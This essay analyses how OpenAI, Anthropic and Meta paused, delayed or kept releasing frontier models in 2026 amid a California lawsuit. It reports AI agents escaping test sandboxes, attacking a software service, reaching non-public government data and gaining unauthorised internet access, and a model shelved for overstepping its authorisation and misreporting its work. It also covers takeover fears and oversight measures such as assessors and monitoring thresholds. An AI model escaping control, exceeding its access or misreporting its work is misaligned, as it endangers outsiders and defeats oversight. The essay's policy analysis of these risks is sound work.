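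Two earlier events weaken that view. In September a group of AI researchers said they had evidence that OpenAI agents were behind a May attack on a popular software service that involved some of the same behaviour. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If both accounts are right, OpenAI either knew about at least one case by July and had reason to expect another, or its monitoring had already failed twice. In CBS News' wording, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape before the attack. If OpenAI saw the signs and ignored them to stay on schedule, that would implicate competition much more clearly than if it never saw them.

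Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI itself reported these incidents to his office as times it had lost control of agents during testing, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count also depends on how hard OpenAI looked for such incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Anthropic, Meta and Google did have breaches too, but this doesn't settle whether haste was to blame, because similar accidents would also happen at every company if they were all rushing.

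If records showed that managers had refused a dated request for more time or staff to secure the test environment because of a launch, they would connect the breach to competition. The closest available evidence is what employees told Reuters about OpenAI's unreviewed sandboxes and its managers' concern with rivals. California's lawsuit could bring such records out, though the state may not need them to win. It accuses OpenAI of unfair or misleading business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the wider community. Neither claim seems to depend on why OpenAI ran the tests as it did.

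The financial penalties could be tiny. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of revenue at OpenAI's September rate, though a court could count violations differently. The state also asks for orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which would affect the company much more.

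### What OpenAI stopped

For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Axios reported at the time that the pause covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI did not start its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

A broader pause came in September, after an internal model got round safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls the pause brief but reports, on 17 November, that training had "only recently resumed", with the models cut off from the internet. The pause therefore lasted at most about eight weeks.

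In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, and one would be hard to calculate. Chips freed by the pause can serve customers or run other experiments, so the main loss is probably time. Eight weeks is most of a three-month lead over a rival, and losing that much time could put OpenAI behind if its lead is one month. But people who train models can use a pause to prepare data and plan the next run, so the next model may be delayed by less than eight weeks.

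According to TheWrap, Brockman told a New York Times conference on 18 November that OpenAI had also redirected 25% of its production engineers to security around August. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* instead reports Brockman as saying that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint". Those projects might occupy far more or far fewer than a quarter of the engineers, and a sprint is temporary. Knowing whether the engineers still work on security would show whether OpenAI changed its priorities or only dealt with an emergency.

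Either version is evidence that a company in a close race can move resources towards safety within weeks. If OpenAI could spare this many engineers in August and still launch its flagship model in early September, it could presumably have spared some of them in June, before the breach.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in late September it held the model back because, in words quoted by Bloomberg, it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers who wanted a better Astra waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. OpenAI didn't hold back GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model in the same series, and customers were already paying for it when its successor arrived.

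Altman wrote in September that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the risks are under control, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He acknowledged that such steps slow the company down but thought them worthwhile, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Safety cases could prove more important than the pauses because they are a lasting change that adds a little time to every such run. They are also prepared early enough to cover internal testing, where the July breach happened. Their value depends on who can reject one, which Altman's statement doesn't make clear.

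### What Anthropic and Meta held back

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also reassigned roughly 150 engineers. In November it reported further changes to its testing rules, including temporarily stopping some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame.

Anthropic then took its largest step, delaying pretraining of its next frontier model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, described this and other steps Anthropic was taking on its own, and proposed AI legislation. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would let Anthropic improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that determine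 how a model works. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, particularly if progress is speeding up. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a full stop of six weeks would lose as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year earlier.

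Anthropic is still running smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the delay, as Amodei acknowledges in a note described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the models Anthropic already sells are unaffected. Customers were not expecting to use the new model this winter, so any losses from the delay will come later in 2027.

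Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The latest transfers come mainly from the teams that train and run its most advanced models. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's workforce but a larger share of those teams. The dozens moved earlier may include some of the 150 engineers from August, so adding the figures could count some people twice.

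These transfers bear on the second link and are evidence against the critics' claim. Anthropic named the teams that lost people, which few companies do when they announce a safety effort. Mathur also reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The repairs show a great deal of work, but also how many weaknesses a company known for caution had accumulated while it was growing. Amodei said that AI-driven searches were finding problems on this scale across the industry.

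Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. This is a first, experimental limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves. The limit is mild, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, a hypothetical interval, the wait would take up about 12% of the time between models.

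Meta's five-month delay of its Muse agent, which began in April, came earliest.

| Step | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, with one large run on hold until 28 August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | The release of GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September |
| OpenAI's September pause | At most about eight weeks | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models and the launch of Dots |
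| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent, with a replacement nearly two months later | The release of one model | Sales of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic's August pause | Several weeks | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | The first training stage of its next frontier model | Smaller experiments and sales of existing models |
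| Meta's delay of Muse | About five months | The launch of the agent | Development of the agent |

### What the companies still released

OpenAI kept up its pace of releases through the autumn. In October it gave GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. On 23 November it added a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation to its paid ChatGPT plans.

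In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claimed to beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. It also cut Astra's prices by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Whatever its other effects, the September pause did not keep OpenAI from competing on quality and price within two months.

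OpenAI rates the conversational version of GPT-6.2 as Critical for cyberattacks, its highest level, and High for biological and chemical risks. It says the model has the same kinds of safeguards as GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The release shows that OpenAI's new caution did not rule out selling a model in its top risk category to ordinary subscribers, though doing so need not be reckless if the safeguards work.

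OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra also make it less clear why the company shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI had criticized how GPT-6.1 reported its work to users, among other things, but it found faults in GPT-6.2's reporting too. GPT-6.1's reporting may have been much worse, or GPT-6.2 may have improved enough in other areas to outweigh its reporting faults. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing both models' results on the tests that led it to reject GPT-6.1.

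### Share offerings

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the company raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety concerns, according to TheWrap. Altman said the company still plans to go public eventually.

Safety may have been one of several reasons OpenAI waited to list its shares. A listing can add to the pressure to launch, because shareholders see results every quarter and many employees can watch their wealth rise and fall with the share price. By waiting, OpenAI avoids some of that pressure during a difficult period for safety. But it was also arranging new private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, so it didn't need a listing to pay for its chips. A lawsuit from its home state also made it an awkward time to sell shares.

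Anthropic's timing attracted suspicion too. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's first call for a slower pace, in September, for marketing before the share sale, though Alberto himself chose to take the proposal at face value. The November delay fits the marketing theory less well, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after the listing, when it already had the money, and gave up training time instead of only promising to be careful.

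Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. A single day's movement is weak evidence, since other news can move a price and press reports had already mentioned a delay in training. But a rise of that size would be surprising if shareholders generally thought a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose its competitive position. Executives may therefore overestimate how much investors demand speed, at least when the delay affects a future model and not current sales.

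### Slowing down together

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for joint action. He wrote that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that extra time would now be useful because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He also worried that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

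He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded assessors, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed that development should slow down, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing", but these statements didn't commit them to anything. Altman's promise to match the embedded assessors was more substantial. On 16 November, the day California filed its lawsuit, OpenAI announced that METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, would assess its models' safety. The prospect of a lawsuit may have hurried the announcement, but it can't have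 been the only reason, because OpenAI had already run a pilot with outside assessors.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a problem that assessors address: AI companies don't know enough about each other's safety practices. Asked on 18 November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He said "the race dynamic in the fog of war" was bad. Twelve days later, he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

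Fudenberg and Koh's model supports his concern, because restraint is easier in the model when each firm can see what the other is doing. Assessors could provide that information, but only if they are allowed to share it. A METR employee who sees that one company has shortened its tests may be bound to keep quiet about it, and OpenAI has already redacted some of METR's findings. An assessor who can say publicly whether a company is keeping its promises, without revealing how its models work, would do more to reassure that company's rivals than one who writes a private report.

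The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. Amodei said it advocates steps similar to embedded assessors across the industry. But the accord is voluntary, and a signatory that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Askell and colleagues' comparison of the nuclear and chemical industries suggests that such schemes work best when a regulator backs them.

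Joint limits on speed are legally harder. Antitrust law generally prevents competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse products. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to release nothing new before March, a court might find the agreement illegal even if both companies sincerely wanted more time for safety. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

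Altman thought the companies could begin without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The two positions are compatible. The measures Altman had in mind were hiring auditors, writing safety cases and pausing a company's own training, none of which requires an agreement with a rival. Antitrust law could become a barrier when each company will slow down only if the others do, as in the race models, but it is a poor excuse for not taking the steps a company could take alone.

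On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed common thresholds that a model could pass only with sufficient safeguards. They suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI has begun to publish its own perplexity figures despite their commercial sensitivity, and rivals can compare them with their own if they test on the same text. Perplexity can miss increases in the danger of agents, because further training can make a model much better at using tools and pursuing goals without improving its text prediction. OpenAI also wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model, which is closer to what went wrong in July.

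Amodei doubts that voluntary measures will reach every company. Mathur reports that he wants a law requiring companies to assess risks before they train or internally use a new frontier model, and allowing regulators to block any model that is too dangerous. A law would solve the antitrust problem and also apply to companies that have made no voluntary commitments.

Trump rejected a slowdown in September, according to Alberto, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times newspaper called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Competition between countries therefore limited what competing companies could agree on, although Lotz notes that calls for restrictions were growing in Washington by the end of November.

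Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy it, which its leaders have long described as a "race to the top". Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to match the embedded assessors fits his account. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

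In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi uses that admission to criticize Anthropic, arguing that its race to build superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that a company in second place can still set a good example. The autumn's events partly support this criticism. OpenAI's leaders answered the November essay within hours and endorsed limits on superintelligence, but they announced no new delay.

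### Caution before and after public harm

The timing of most of these steps supports the less flattering view of the companies. OpenAI moved its engineers and paused training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It stopped training its most capable models in September, after another model got onto the internet. OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as Bonta's lawsuit notes, but it took a public breach to make the company secure its tests.

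Meta's delay is the best counterexample, because it began in April, before any of the disclosures. Muse was several months late, while a free alternative, OpenClaw, was already popular. But Muse was going to handle people's email and payments, and a serious early fault could have ruined the product. The delay fits the economic models of ordinary product safety, which predict that a company will wait when a failure would hurt its own customers. It is not evidence that Meta would wait as long if the danger were to outsiders.

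The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is ambiguous for a similar reason. OpenAI rejected it after internal tests, before any customer had used it, but its faults would also have made it hard to sell, and the company was under intense scrutiny at the time. A better test would be a model that customers would happily buy without ever noticing its faults.

Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closer to that test, because customers can't see how well Anthropic protects its weights and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Amodei said nothing had gone wrong to prompt the delay, but it came after a summer of breaches, two disclosures by Anthropic and public warnings from its staff. It is therefore impossible to know whether the company would have done the same in a quieter year. Its decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, suggests it might have.

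If Anthropic's safety work is unfinished in January and OpenAI or Google has just released a stronger model, Amodei will face the harder decision of whether to extend the delay, as he said he would, or start the training run.
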